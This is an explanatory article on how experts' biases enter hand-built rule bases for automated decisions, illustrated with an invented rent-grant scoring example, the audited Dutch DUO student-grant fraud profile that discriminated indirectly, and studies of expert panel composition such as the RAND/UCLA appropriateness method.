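# Human bias in expert-derived rule bases for automated decisions, and the elicitation methods used to reduce it

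## What an expert-derived rule base is and what counts as bias in it

A rule base is the set of conditions, conclusions, cut-offs and weights that an automated system applies to each case. ISO/IEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines a rule-based system as one that draws inferences by applying if-then rules to a set of facts. Some organisations use a program to learn the elements of the rule base from records of past cases. Others build an expert-derived rule base from the answers of people with long experience of the work, such as physicians, fraud investigators or benefit officers. Elicitation is the process of drawing out and recording what those experts know or judge. If a rule is based on an expert's wrong judgement, the system repeats the error in every case the rule applies to.

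### An invented example

Suppose that a city office pays emergency grants to tenants who are behind with their rent. Its caseworkers supply two rules:

- Rule 1: if the household's income is above €2,500 a month, then refuse the application.
- Rule 2: if the tenant has missed two or more rent payments, then conclude that eviction is likely, with certainty 0.8.

For every application that survives Rule 1, the system computes a score:

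S = Σ wᵢxᵢ = 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃

Each x stands for a criterion, a feature of the case that the rules use, and each w is a weight, the number that sets how much the criterion counts. x₁ is the certainty from Rule 2 (0.8 if the rule applies, otherwise 0), x₂ is 1 if children live in the home, and x₃ is 1 if the tenant has lost a job in the past six months. The office pays if S is at least 7.

Vera has an income of €2,400, has missed two payments, has a child and still has her job. Her score is 5 × 0.8 + 3 + 0 = 7, so she gets the grant. Tomas has an income of €1,800, has missed two payments, has no children, has lost his job and is seriously ill. His score is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6, so he does not get the grant.

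### Where such systems run today

Medicine is the best-documented field. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues, 2025) calls rule-based decision support one of the most mature and widely adopted uses of AI in clinics, though only four of the 28 studies it found were randomised trials. Most clinical decision support in operation consists of rules, according to *Vaccination Schedules Recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (2025), a paper on turning the American vaccination schedules into computer-processable rules. Most American hospitals buy their medication rules from a commercial supplier and then choose which alerts to use, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (2026), so experts' judgement enters at both steps. Physicians in South Korea's large referral hospitals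 override 73% of the alerts from the national drug-review system, which *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) attributes largely to alert fatigue.

Public agencies use expert-derived rule bases to check who is eligible for a benefit and to select people for fraud checks. The Dutch student-grant agency, for example, selected people for fraud checks using a risk profile built on staff experience.

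European law leaves it unclear whether such a system counts as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include expert systems built on knowledge that human experts encoded among those covered by the EU's AI Act, but also repeat the Act's statement that its definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The rent-grant rules seem to fit both descriptions. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, criticized this contradiction in the February 2025 draft, but the July version kept both passages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

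Getting rules out of experts has long been difficult. In the 1980s companies and universities built many "expert systems", programs meant to reproduce a specialist's problem-solving. This created a new occupation, the knowledge engineer, who questions experts and turns their answers into rules. Freiling, Alexander and colleagues (1985), working at the electronics firm Tektronix, wrote in *Starting a Knowledge Engineering Project* that beginning such a project was hard even for people who had done it before, partly because the usual methods of planning software did not carry over. In November 1986 researchers met in Banff to discuss the problem, and their papers are collected in AAAI's *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop* (1986). Part of the difficulty comes from expertise itself. Patel and Shortliffe (2014), in *Human-Intensive Techniques*, explain that experienced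 clinicians skip steps when they describe what they do because they work with compiled rules of thumb.

### What the experts supply

Experts contribute five kinds of judgement to a rule base, and a mistake in any of them can change a decision. The table changes one judgement at a time and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Judgement | In the example | A change that alters a decision |
|---|---|---|
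| Which criteria count | Eviction risk, children, job loss | Nobody named serious illness. With a weight of 2 for illness, Tomas would score 8 and get the grant. |
| Which conditions and cut-offs apply | €2,500, two missed payments, 7 points | If Rule 2 required three missed payments, Vera would score 3 and get nothing. |
| Which weights the criteria carry | 5, 3 and 2 | With a weight of 2 for children, Vera would score 6 and get nothing. |
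| How certain a conclusion is | 0.8 for eviction | With a certainty of 0.6, Vera would score 6 and get nothing. |
| How to settle disagreements | Two caseworkers proposed 4 and 2 as the weight for children, and the office took the mean | Had the office followed the senior caseworker, who said 2, Vera would score 6 and get nothing. |

The errors differ in how widely they affect people and how easily a reviewer can spot them. A slightly wrong weight matters only to people near the cut-off. If Vera had also lost her job, for example, she would score 9, and one point less would not harm her. Rule 1 is harsher because it excludes a household with €2,501 whatever its score. A missing criterion is the hardest error to notice. Tomas's file shows three correctly applied criteria but doesn't mention the illness, because nobody asked about it.

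A criterion can also look neutral but sort people by something else, such as whether they are self-employed. If "lost a job" requires a letter of dismissal, a self-employed decorator whose orders have stopped gets 0 for x₃. ISO/IEC give a similar example, in which a developer splits applicants by whether they receive a regular income in their bank account. This rule disadvantages the self-employed, and therefore also the groups in the region that tend to be self-employed.

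Experts perform some of the five tasks better than others. Lehner and Adelman (1990), in *Behavioural decision theory and it's implication for knowledge engineering*, reported that most judgement researchers favoured interviewing experts to find out which factors matter, but did not trust them to combine those factors into an overall assessment. They added that researchers had done very little of this work in actual knowledge-engineering projects.

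### Two reference points for bias

ISO/IEC define bias broadly, as any consistent pattern of treating some people, groups or things differently from others, and note that classification is impossible without it. By this definition the rent-grant rules are biased towards families with children, as the office intended. Someone looking for errors needs to define bias more narrowly, as a systematic departure from a standard, and to name that standard.

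*A Flexible Six-Step Program for Defining and Handling Bias in Knowledge Elicitation* (Meyer, Booker and Bradshaw, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of bias by the standard each departs from. Motivational bias occurs when interest, loyalty or the wish to please makes an expert report something other than what they actually think. Cognitive bias occurs when the expert's thinking departs systematically from a norm of rationality or a fact, such as the laws of probability or the recorded rate of evictions.

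Suppose Rule 2 has a certainty of 0.8, but the records support 0.6. One caseworker gives 0.8 even though she believes 0.6, because she wants more tenants to get money. Her colleague believes 0.8 is right because he remembers the evictions he has seen and forgets the tenants who caught up with their payments. Both errors put the same number in the rule and do the same harm, but they need different remedies. She already knows the right answer, so showing her statistics won't help, but a private interview, a requirement to justify the figure, or a second expert with no stake in the outcome might. A private interview won't help her colleague, who needs the records or a question that makes him count the tenants who stayed.

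The colleague's error can also be one of logic. Suppose that 80% of the tenants who face eviction have missed two payments, and 20% of those who do not. If half of all applicants face eviction, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of eviction after two missed payments as

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

If only 5% of applicants face eviction, it gives

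(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

and Vera's score falls below 4. Lehner and Adelman warn that an expert is just as likely to state "with certainty 0.8" in the second situation as in the first, because people tend to ignore how common the conclusion is to begin with. This particular mistake is fairly easy to repair. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, advise asking for the starting frequency and the strength of the evidence separately and letting arithmetic combine them. They class some other cognitive biases, and all motivational ones, as hard to correct.

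The two kinds of bias are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call a bias motivational whenever the desirability of an outcome influences the judgement, consciously or not. Their example is software planners who underestimate a project's duration even when nobody presses them to. These planners believe their estimates, so the estimates are biased relative to the project's actual duration but not relative to what the planners think. That distinction is probably a better guide to choosing a remedy than the label "motivational", because a promise of anonymity will not change a sincere belief.

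An expert's report can also differ from their thinking without any motive. Lehner and Adelman speculate that experts state rules more strongly than they would judge a real case. For example, an expert might give a rule a probability of 0.8 but say 0.6 when shown a case in which only the rule's conditions are known. In the rent office, that gap is enough to decide Vera's application. A knowledge engineer creates a similar discrepancy by writing "two missed payments" when the caseworker meant two in a row. Asking the expert to judge concrete cases can reveal both problems.

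Neither standard is fully reliable. An expert's thinking cannot be observed directly, and researchers have long disputed how well people can report their own reasoning. They have more confidence in reports from people who think aloud while solving a problem than in later explanations. Lehner and Adelman point out that a theory of rational choice counts as a norm because people accept its axioms, so if experts understand a result and still reject it, the norm itself comes into question. Records of outcomes are a more reliable standard, where they exist.

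### Random inconsistency and disagreement over values

An error is a bias only if it leans one way. A caseworker who puts the certainty at 0.5 on Monday and 0.7 on Thursday, with nothing new learned in between, is inconsistent, and the usual word for such scatter is noise. Let the right value be t, and let each of n experts report t + b + eᵢ, where b is a bias they all share and the eᵢ are independent random errors with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of their average is then

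b² + σ²/n

Adding experts reduces the random error in their average but not the bias they share. If the correct value t is 0.6, the shared bias is 0.2 and the standard deviation σ of individual errors is 0.1, then going from one caseworker to 25 cuts the random error from 0.1 to 0.02, but the average stays near 0.8. Close agreement among experts is therefore not evidence that they are right.

Writing an expert's noisy judgment into a rule turns its random error into a constant offset, which is what ISO/IEC mean by statistical bias. If the wavering caseworker happens to say 0.7 on the day of the interview, the system uses 0.7 for every tenant from then on. The office does gain consistency, because two tenants with identical facts now get identical answers.

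Experts can also disagree honestly about values without anyone being mistaken. Two caseworkers may agree on every fact about evictions and still differ on whether a child in the home should count for more than a lost job. ISO/IEC describes a university whose admissions office wants scholarships spread across regions while a professor wants one for a particular deserving student. It concludes that such priorities can conflict legitimately and that no redesign will reconcile them, so the designers should state them openly. Averaging the two caseworkers' weights, as the rent office did, hides the choice between priorities.

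Whether a weight expresses a fact or a value depends on the purpose of the score. In a score that predicts fraud, a criterion's weight is a factual claim that could be refuted with records of past cases. In a score that ranks need, the weight reflects how much the office cares about that criterion. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt explain that experts usually estimate how each option performs on the criteria, while the people responsible for the decision supply the weights. If the same experts supply both, they are making a policy decision that they may have no mandate to make. Value weights can still be biased if they differ from the person's own considered view, as when a manager gives three criteria equal weight only because equal numbers came easily.

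### The main biases in brief

Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgements close to a starting value. If the knowledge engineer asks whether €2,500 sounds right as an income limit, experts will tend to give answers close to €2,500. Availability is the tendency to overrate the probability of events that come to mind easily, so one dramatic eviction last month can raise the certainty that an expert assigns in Rule 2.

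Experts are overconfident when the ranges they give are too narrow, or the certainty they state is too high, for their actual accuracy. They can also be overconfident that a list is complete, as when the caseworkers feel sure that there are only three criteria.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and credit evidence that fits a belief one already holds, and to neglect evidence against it. A caseworker who is convinced that job loss leads to eviction will look for tenants who were evicted after losing their jobs. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt classify this as a motivational bias because they attribute it to a desire to confirm the belief, while ISO/IEC classify it as a cognitive bias.

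Panel dominance occurs when one member or faction influences a group's result more than their evidence warrants. It can arise even if every member's private judgement is sound, because junior caseworkers may withhold their better figures after a senior colleague has spoken.

These tendencies do not appear in every judgement. Lehner and Adelman cite a 1984 literature review which found that nearly as many experiments showed good human judgement as showed poor judgement, but that researchers cited the ones showing poor judgement far more often.

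## How staff experience became a discriminatory rule: the Dutch student-grant case

DUO, the Dutch government agency that pays student grants, gives a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO gave every recipient of the higher grant a risk score, which staff used to choose whose homes inspectors would visit. People, not a machine-learning program, wrote the rules behind the score. DUO later commissioned an audit from Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that tests algorithms for bias. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the resulting report, uses more than 125 internal documents to reconstruct how the rules came about and what they did, though some papers from 2010 no longer exist.

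### From a workshop to three criteria

In 2007, welfare investigators in the eastern region of Twente told the government that they regularly found students abusing the grant. DUO's predecessor could then do little more than compare addresses in the registers. After questions in parliament in 2009, the agency held a workshop that October with the Twente investigators, prosecutors and the education ministry, followed by a pilot in Twente. The agency proposed criteria, the investigators looked into students who met them, and together they refined the list based on the results. Their first list contained the distance between student and parents, the distance between student and school, many people registered at one address, and moves at certain times.

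Staff chose these criteria from experience, from what was called "common sense" in the workshops, and by reading lists of students to look for patterns. They noticed, for example, two families whose children had each registered at the other family's address. In early 2010 four large cities joined the pilot, and in March a second workshop covered risk profiling. The participants came from enforcement and government. Algorithm Audit notes that no students were involved, though they might have pointed out assumptions the officials shared.

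The finished profile used three criteria: type of education, age, and distance to the parents' address. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (November 2024), DUO thought that younger students and students at "lower" levels of education lived away from home less often, and that students registered close to their parents were more likely to be living with them.

A sensible expert might well make the argument about education, but it leaves out how often each group cheats. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 vocational students and 600 of every 1,000 university students live with their parents, and that 1% of those at home falsely claim the higher grant. Then 8 of 208 vocational claims are false (3.8%), against 6 of 406 university claims (1.5%), and DUO would be right to look harder at vocational students. But if 3% of the university students at home cheat, 18 of 418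 university claims are false (4.3%) and the order reverses. Staff may have known who tended to live at home, but they also needed to know the cheating rates, and the auditors found no documented evidence for the choice of criteria.

### The weights and the formula

In 2010 DUO worked out the weights from data on 934 students. Nobody can now tell how it selected them, or whether it did so at random. The surviving spreadsheet has lost its formulas, so the auditors could not retrace the calculation either. The resulting rule was

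score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

- R1 is the education factor: 1.2 for vocational levels 1 and 2, 1.1 for vocational levels 3 and 4, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university.
- R2 comes from a table that combines age and distance, with more points for young students and generally more for short distances.
- R3 depends on whether the student's age in DUO's files differs from that in the municipal register, and on how long the student has lived away from home.

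Scores ranged from 0 to 180. DUO sorted them into five categories, from very high to very low risk. If it could not calculate how far a student lived from their parents, it put the student in a sixth category, "unknown".

Suppose two students of the same age live equally far from their parents, and R2 + R3 = 60 for both. A student at the lowest vocational level would score 1.2 × 60 = 72, while a university student would score 0.8 × 60 = 48. The vocational student's score is 50% higher because of education alone. Since R1 multiplies the rest of the score, the gap grows from 8 points when R2 + R3 is 20 to 40 points when it is 100. Education therefore made the largest difference in points for students who already scored high on the other criteria.

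### How past suspicion becomes a weight

The missing information about the 934 students matters because of case-selection bias, the error that arises when a rule is based on cases that were not drawn at random. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 students, and 4% of each group abuse the grant. Investigators distrust group A, so they check 300 of its members and only 100 members of group B. They find 12 cases in A and 4 in B. Anyone who reads the files sees that three quarters of the known abusers belong to group A, and may give that group three times the weight. In the next round, investigators again check 300 and 100 students and find 12 and 4 cases, which appears to confirm the weight.

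Dividing the number of cases by the number of checks gives the same rate, 4%, for both groups. This works only if the investigators chose comparable students in both groups. If they checked only the obviously suspicious students in group B, its rate will look too high.

The accounting firm PwC investigated DUO's checks for the ministry. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* quotes its finding that people already knew in 2010 that DUO's employees mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits. Some of the 934 students may have come from such selections, in which case the weights reflect the same preference, but how those students were selected is undocumented.

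The loop could do harm even without regular updates to the weights. DUO's annual reports showed how much abuse it found among students its own process had selected, and a high figure made the profile look sound. DUO considered adjusting the profile in 2015 and reviewed it in 2018, after a scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits, but left it unchanged both times. According to Algorithm Audit, DUO checked in the 2018 review whether the profile discriminated directly, by using a protected characteristic as a criterion. It apparently did not check for indirect discrimination, in which neutral criteria put a protected group at a disadvantage.

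### What the random samples supported

DUO and the government's audit service drew random samples of grant recipients in 2014 and 2017 to estimate the total amount of abuse. Algorithm Audit later used these samples to test the criteria, because investigators had checked the students in them regardless of score. The table shows the share of students in each group who turned out to be abusing the grant, with some of DUO's finer categories merged.

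| Criterion and assumption | 2014 sample (387 students) | 2017 sample (293 students, all vocational) |
|---|---|---|
| Education: more abuse at "lower" levels | Vocational 7.4%, higher professional 3.3%, university 2.4% | Levels 1–2 7.5%, levels 3–4 2.9% |
| Age: more abuse among the young | Under 21 0.7%, 21 and over 5.2% | Under 21 5.4%, 21 and over 2.4% |
| Distance: more abuse close to the parents | Within 5 km 14.1%, farther or unknown 1.3% | Within 5 km 1.1%, farther or unknown 5.0% |
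| Total score: more abuse in the two highest categories | Two highest 14.3%, all others 2.1% | Two highest 1.8%, all others 4.9% |

Of the three criteria, distance had the best support. In 2014, 10 of the 14 abusers were registered within 5 km of their parents, compared with 71 of the 387 students. This pattern was absent in 2017. The age pattern contradicted the profile in 2014 and matched it in 2017. For education, the only statistically significant difference was between vocational levels 3–4 and university in 2014. The auditors concluded that the samples supported some distance bands but not the use of age or education, and that two risk categories would have been better justified than six.

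These samples are small, with 14 and 11 cases of abuse, so a larger one might have supported a criterion that failed here. The auditors also compared each of the nine distance bands with every other. With 36 comparisons, one or two would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if distance made no difference.

Unlike the 2014 sample, the 2017 sample contains only vocational students, because in 2015 the government replaced the grant for new students in higher education with a loan. Among the 68 vocational students in the 2014 sample, the auditors also found no significant differences by distance, though such a small group is weak evidence. After 2015, DUO was therefore applying the profile almost entirely to vocational students, for whom the samples support it least.

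### A second selection by hand

DUO's staff chose which students to visit. They went through the list region by region, broadly from high scores to low, but could depart from that order. They had instructions to pick out students in the top three categories who were registered near their parents, with elderly people who were not relatives, or in a home with less than 12 square metres per resident, and to leave out couples, single parents and residents of student houses. DUO had stopped checking student houses after 2013, when visits to 366 students in Groningen found little abuse and ran into practical and legal difficulties.

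So staff were counting distance a second time. In 2014, students registered in the same postcode as their parents but at a different address had an average score of 104, 3.7 times the general average of 28.2. Their chance of being selected for a visit was 10.8%, 8.3 times the average of 1.3%. Algorithm Audit interprets the difference as a strong overreaction by staff, probably caused by the instructions. The two random samples included 12 such students, and none was abusing the grant, though 12 is too few to conclude much.

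The comparison of 8.3 with 3.7 is weaker evidence of double counting than it looks. DUO visited only about one recipient in 77, and a cut-off near the top of a ranking magnifies differences between groups' average scores. Even if staff had selected only by highest score, students living close to their parents would probably have received far more than 3.7 times their share of the visits. The wording of the instructions is better evidence, and so is a comparison of students within the same risk category, which became possible a few months later.

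### The figures on migration background

DUO held no data on its students' origins, so the first audit could not measure whether the profile worked against students with a migration background, meaning those who were born abroad or have a parent who was. In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied grouped figures on more than 300,000 recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses them to follow students with a non-European background through the process. In 2014 they made up

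- 22.0% of all recipients of the higher grant,
- 36.0% of those whom the profile rated as high risk,
- 63.2% of those whom staff selected for a check,
- 86.3% of those whom DUO found to be abusing the grant.

Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were 2.0 times as likely to receive a high-risk rating and 6.2 times as likely to be selected by hand. Within the high-risk group they were still 5.5 times as likely to be selected, so the score alone cannot explain the disparity. Staff's lists showed each student's name, but Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual officials were prejudiced. It notes that instructions such as excluding student houses could have had the same effect, but it did not investigate which explanation was right.

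The profile did not include origin, but education level and distance from the parents' home acted as proxies, which are apparently neutral features correlated with a protected characteristic. In 2014, 63.3% of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, against 13.2% at university. The share was 42.1% among students registered within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11.1% among those more than 50 km away. Age partly offset these effects, because students with a non-European background tended to be older and the profile gave older students fewer points.

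In 2019, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to receive a high-risk rating (0.9 times as likely), partly because DUO did not know the parents' address for many of them, which put them in the "unknown" category. Staff still selected them 3.6 times as often. An audit of the score alone could have missed this disparity.

### Whether the results justify the profile

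DUO could defend the process on the grounds that its checks found abuse much more often than random samples did. The checks found abuse in 1,238 of 3,179 cases in 2014 (38.9%) and in 330 of 934 in 2019 (35.3%), compared with 3.6% and 3.8% in the random samples. The 934 cases from 2019 are a different group from the 934 students behind the weights. Algorithm Audit accepts that the process was effective in this sense.

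Those success rates measure the whole process, including the selection by hand, so they can be high even if a criterion is useless or misleading. The random samples allow a rough separation of the profile's effect from that of the later steps. In 2014, 14.3% of students in the two highest risk categories were abusers, about four times the average. The profile therefore had some value that year, but much of the difference between 14.3% and 38.9% must have come from later steps. In the 2017 sample, only 1.8% of students in the same two categories were abusers, which is below average, yet DUO's checks still found abuse in more than a third of cases two years later. These percentages are based on only seven and two abusers, so they are only indications, but they give no reason to credit age or education with DUO's success.

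The cases of "abuse" were also DUO's own findings, made under a low standard of proof. From December 2011, the agency no longer had to show that a student lived with their parents, only that the student plausibly did not live at the registered address. Amnesty International interviewed Karima, who had studied medicine in Amsterdam while her parents lived in Rotterdam. She had forgotten to change her address in one register, and DUO treated the mismatch as abuse. Journalists found that about one in five students who objected to a decision succeeded, as did a quarter of those who went to court. The random checks may have contained similar errors, so these errors only partly weaken the comparison with them.

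A defender of DUO could make a better argument from the figures on students' origin. If staff had singled out students with a non-European background without cause, one would expect visits to these students to find abuse less often than visits to others. The published counts for 2014 imply that DUO instead found abuse in about 60% of its visits to students with a non-European background and in about 17% of its visits to everyone else.

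Algorithm Audit nonetheless concludes that the data cannot show whether these students abused the grant more often. The profile and manual selection had already shaped both groups, and the random samples were too small to give an independent rate of abuse. Nobody had examined whether the home visits were fair. DUO had noticed "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports, according to Erasmus Magazine, and apparently did nothing about it.

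Even a real difference in abuse between groups would not be enough to justify the profile, because the checks also burden innocent students. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found nothing wrong (roughly 13 in every 1,000, compared with 4). Dutch law allows risk profiles only if the distinctions they draw are suitable, necessary and proportionate. DUO would have had to show this for each criterion, but it had never examined how the profile affected different groups.

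### Apology, repayment and plans for a successor

In June 2023 journalists reported on 376 students whom lawyers had represented against DUO, of whom 367 had a migration background. The minister suspended the profile and ordered random selection. The criteria had been public since 2012, and Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about bias. Amnesty International disagrees, and writes that DUO failed to properly investigate concerns its own employees and lawyers had raised.

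The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. Stultiens, Tseggai and colleagues (2024) asked it to defend the use of education level as a sign of fraud in the parliamentary questions *opleidingsniveau als risico-indicator voor fraude*. Ministers replied in June that education had not been a justified criterion because the samples showed too weak a connection with abuse. They said DUO would stop using it except where a course is directly relevant and a causal link supports its use. They added that Dutch equal-treatment law does not list type of education as a ground of discrimination. Amnesty International argues that giving vocational students higher risk scores still discriminated against them on the basis of social and economic position.

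In October 2024 a district court annulled a decision against one student because DUO had selected the student with a discriminatory profile. In November, according to the trade publication Computable, the Dutch data protection authority reported that the criteria had no objective justification, that the algorithm had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and that its use was therefore unlawful. The same month, the minister announced that the government would reverse all decisions from 2012 to June 2023 that were based on the profile and compensate the students. The government set aside €61 million, according to Computable.

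The minister had also announced plans for a new risk-based system. In their June reply, the ministers required DUO to give solid grounds for the new system's selection process, prevent indirect discrimination, and periodically check that the assumptions still hold. Amnesty International wants a stricter approach, with the law forbidding risk profiling unless the agency can guarantee that the profiling does not discriminate.

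## Choosing the experts and composing the panel

Expert-selection bias is the error that arises when the chosen experts differ systematically from the full range of people with relevant expertise. DUO, for example, took its criteria from investigators, prosecutors and civil servants. Better questioning might have improved their answers, but it could not have supplied students' own knowledge of how they live.

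Organisations that build an unbalanced panel usually do so unintentionally. They invite well-known experts, ask them to suggest others, and take whoever is available. They may also recruit from only one profession because its members are easy to reach, or include people who stand to gain or lose by the rule.

### How well status predicts accuracy

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether highly regarded experts give better answers. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in health, biosecurity and ecology, from relative novices to people with 50 years of experience. Participants introduced themselves, for only about a minute each in two of the workshops, and then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions. A person's status was the average rating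 from the others. Participants then estimated five to ten quantities from their field whose true values the researchers knew. After seeing the group's answers, and in most cases discussing them, they estimated the quantities again.

The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94. In every workshop, people with more years of experience had higher status. The table shows the correlation between status and size of error, so a negative number means that higher-status people gave better answers.

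| Workshop | Participants | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. Their average, weighted by the number of participants, is about −0.18 in both rounds, so status accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy.

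High-status experts may well still be modestly more accurate than others. Nine of the twelve correlations are in that direction, and in a workshop of 20 people a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Five to ten questions also give only a rough measure of a person's accuracy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. But an office that picks one expert by reputation is relying on a much stronger relationship between status and accuracy than this.

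In every workshop but one, the group's average answer was about as good as that of its best-regarded member, or better. In the exception, that member did slightly better. The comparison favors the group because it uses the group's answers from after discussion and the individual's from before. Burgman and colleagues conclude that only a test can identify the accurate members.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 people predict events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and starfish numbers. They, too, found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted how accurate people were on a topic.

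A rule base needs more than the numerical estimates that both studies tested. A caseworker who misjudges the eviction rate may still know which documents tenants struggle to obtain. Experience could be a better guide to who can name the right criteria than to who can estimate accurately, but neither study tested that.

### Who gets nominated and who turns up

Asking experts to name other experts gives more people a say in who joins the panel, but everyone named can still come from one circle of acquaintances. If a fraud investigator names two colleagues and each of them names two more, all seven may have learned the job in the same unit.

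Hemming and colleagues asked participants to name three experts, and three people who would not usually count as experts but might have some insight. They named 85 men and 37 women as experts, and 37 men and 31 women in the second group. The researchers did not know the share of women in the field, so the imbalance among the experts may partly reflect who works there. But the imbalance did not reflect better judgement by the men. When participants gave ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time, the typical woman's ranges contained it 81% of the time and the typical man's 61%, although the women's ranges were also slightly wider. The most accurate participants had joined by routes other than nomination.

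Even when experts are invited from a random list, availability affects who joins the panel. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics on formal consensus development* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) describes an English experiment on group judgement in which general practitioners (GPs) and mental health professionals were invited from national databases. Only 6.8% took part in the groups that met, where places were limited, and 8.8% in the groups that worked entirely by post. Those who accept may have more time or stronger opinions than those who do not.

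### How the RAND/UCLA method turns ratings into rules

A panel's composition matters most when a formula converts its judgements directly into rules. The best-known procedure of this kind is the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1980s to judge when a medical procedure is worth doing. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe the steps:

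1. Staff review the research and divide patients into hundreds or even thousands of detailed scenarios, by symptoms, history and test results.
2. Each expert rates every scenario alone, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). The early panels had nine members, and later ones have had between seven and 15.
3. The experts meet, see how the ratings are spread, discuss the differences and rate again individually. Nobody pushes them towards consensus.
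4. Staff take the median, the middle rating when all nine stand in order. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure "appropriate" for that scenario, 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 1 to 3 "inappropriate".
5. If at least three of the nine members give a rating of 1 to 3 and at least three give a rating of 7 to 9, the panel disagrees, and the scenario counts as "uncertain" whatever its median.

The scenario then works as the condition of a rule and the verdict as its conclusion. Developers in Lausanne put one panel's verdicts about back surgery on a website, where a physician answers six questions about a patient and sees the panel's verdict.

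Suppose that nine experts give the ratings 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7 and only two members gave low ratings, so the verdict is "appropriate". If someone who says 4 replaces one of the members who said 8, the ratings become 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, the median falls to 6, and the verdict changes to "uncertain". If an automated system approves appropriate cases and sends uncertain ones to a member of staff, the choice of one panellist has changed how it handles every future case of this type.

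Replacing one member can also change the verdict without moving the median. If the member who said 5 in the original panel is replaced by someone who says 3, the median stays at 7. But three members are now at the low end and five at the high end, so the panel disagrees and the verdict is again "uncertain".

The median protects against a single extreme opinion. If the member who said 2 had said 1, and the one who said 9 had said 7, the median would be the same. It gives less protection in borderline scenarios. A Spanish panel on heart surgery had to reconsider 90 apparent inconsistencies among some 2,000 scenarios, and in most of them a small shift by one or two members would have changed the verdict.

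Fitch and colleagues also report an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned nominated experts to three parallel panels for each of two procedures. The panels' verdicts on restoring blood flow to the heart were reasonably consistent, but those on hysterectomy were not consistent enough. Fitch and colleagues conjecture that results depend less on who is on the panel when it has solid research to work from, which is not the case for rules based mainly on experience.

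### What happens when the professions change

Random assignment leaves the mix of professions roughly the same. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter et al., 1995) compared how two nine-member panels with different mixes rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. One consisted entirely of chiropractors, who use manipulation routinely. The other had three chiropractors, two orthopaedists, an osteopath, an internist, a neurologist and a family doctor trained in manipulation, according to Dynamic Chiropractic's *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low Back Pain*. Both panels rated manipulation inappropriate more often than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel was more likely to find it appropriate.

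Shekelle and colleagues (1995), in *The Appropriateness of Chiropractic Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back-Pain*, then applied the two sets of criteria to the same patient records, ten from each of eight chiropractors. The care was appropriate in 38% of cases by the mixed panel's criteria and 74% by the chiropractors'. The two sets gave the same result in only 48% of cases, so insurers that based their payment rules on different panels would have made very different decisions.

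With only one panel of each kind, some of that gap could be ordinary variation between panels. But the direction recurs across many studies. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus development methods* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) collected 22 studies that compared members within panels and 30 that compared whole panels. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than those who do not. People whose work was subject to a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than outsiders were. Apart from specialty, the review found little general evidence on which member characteristics matter.

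In the English experiment, 346 clinicians in 20 groups rated treatments for chronic fatigue, irritable bowel syndrome and back pain. Carpenter and colleagues found that ratings differed most by profession and less by age and sex. For chronic fatigue, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower on the nine-point scale than mental health professionals did. In the worked example above, the verdict would change if one or two people near the middle shifted their ratings by that much.

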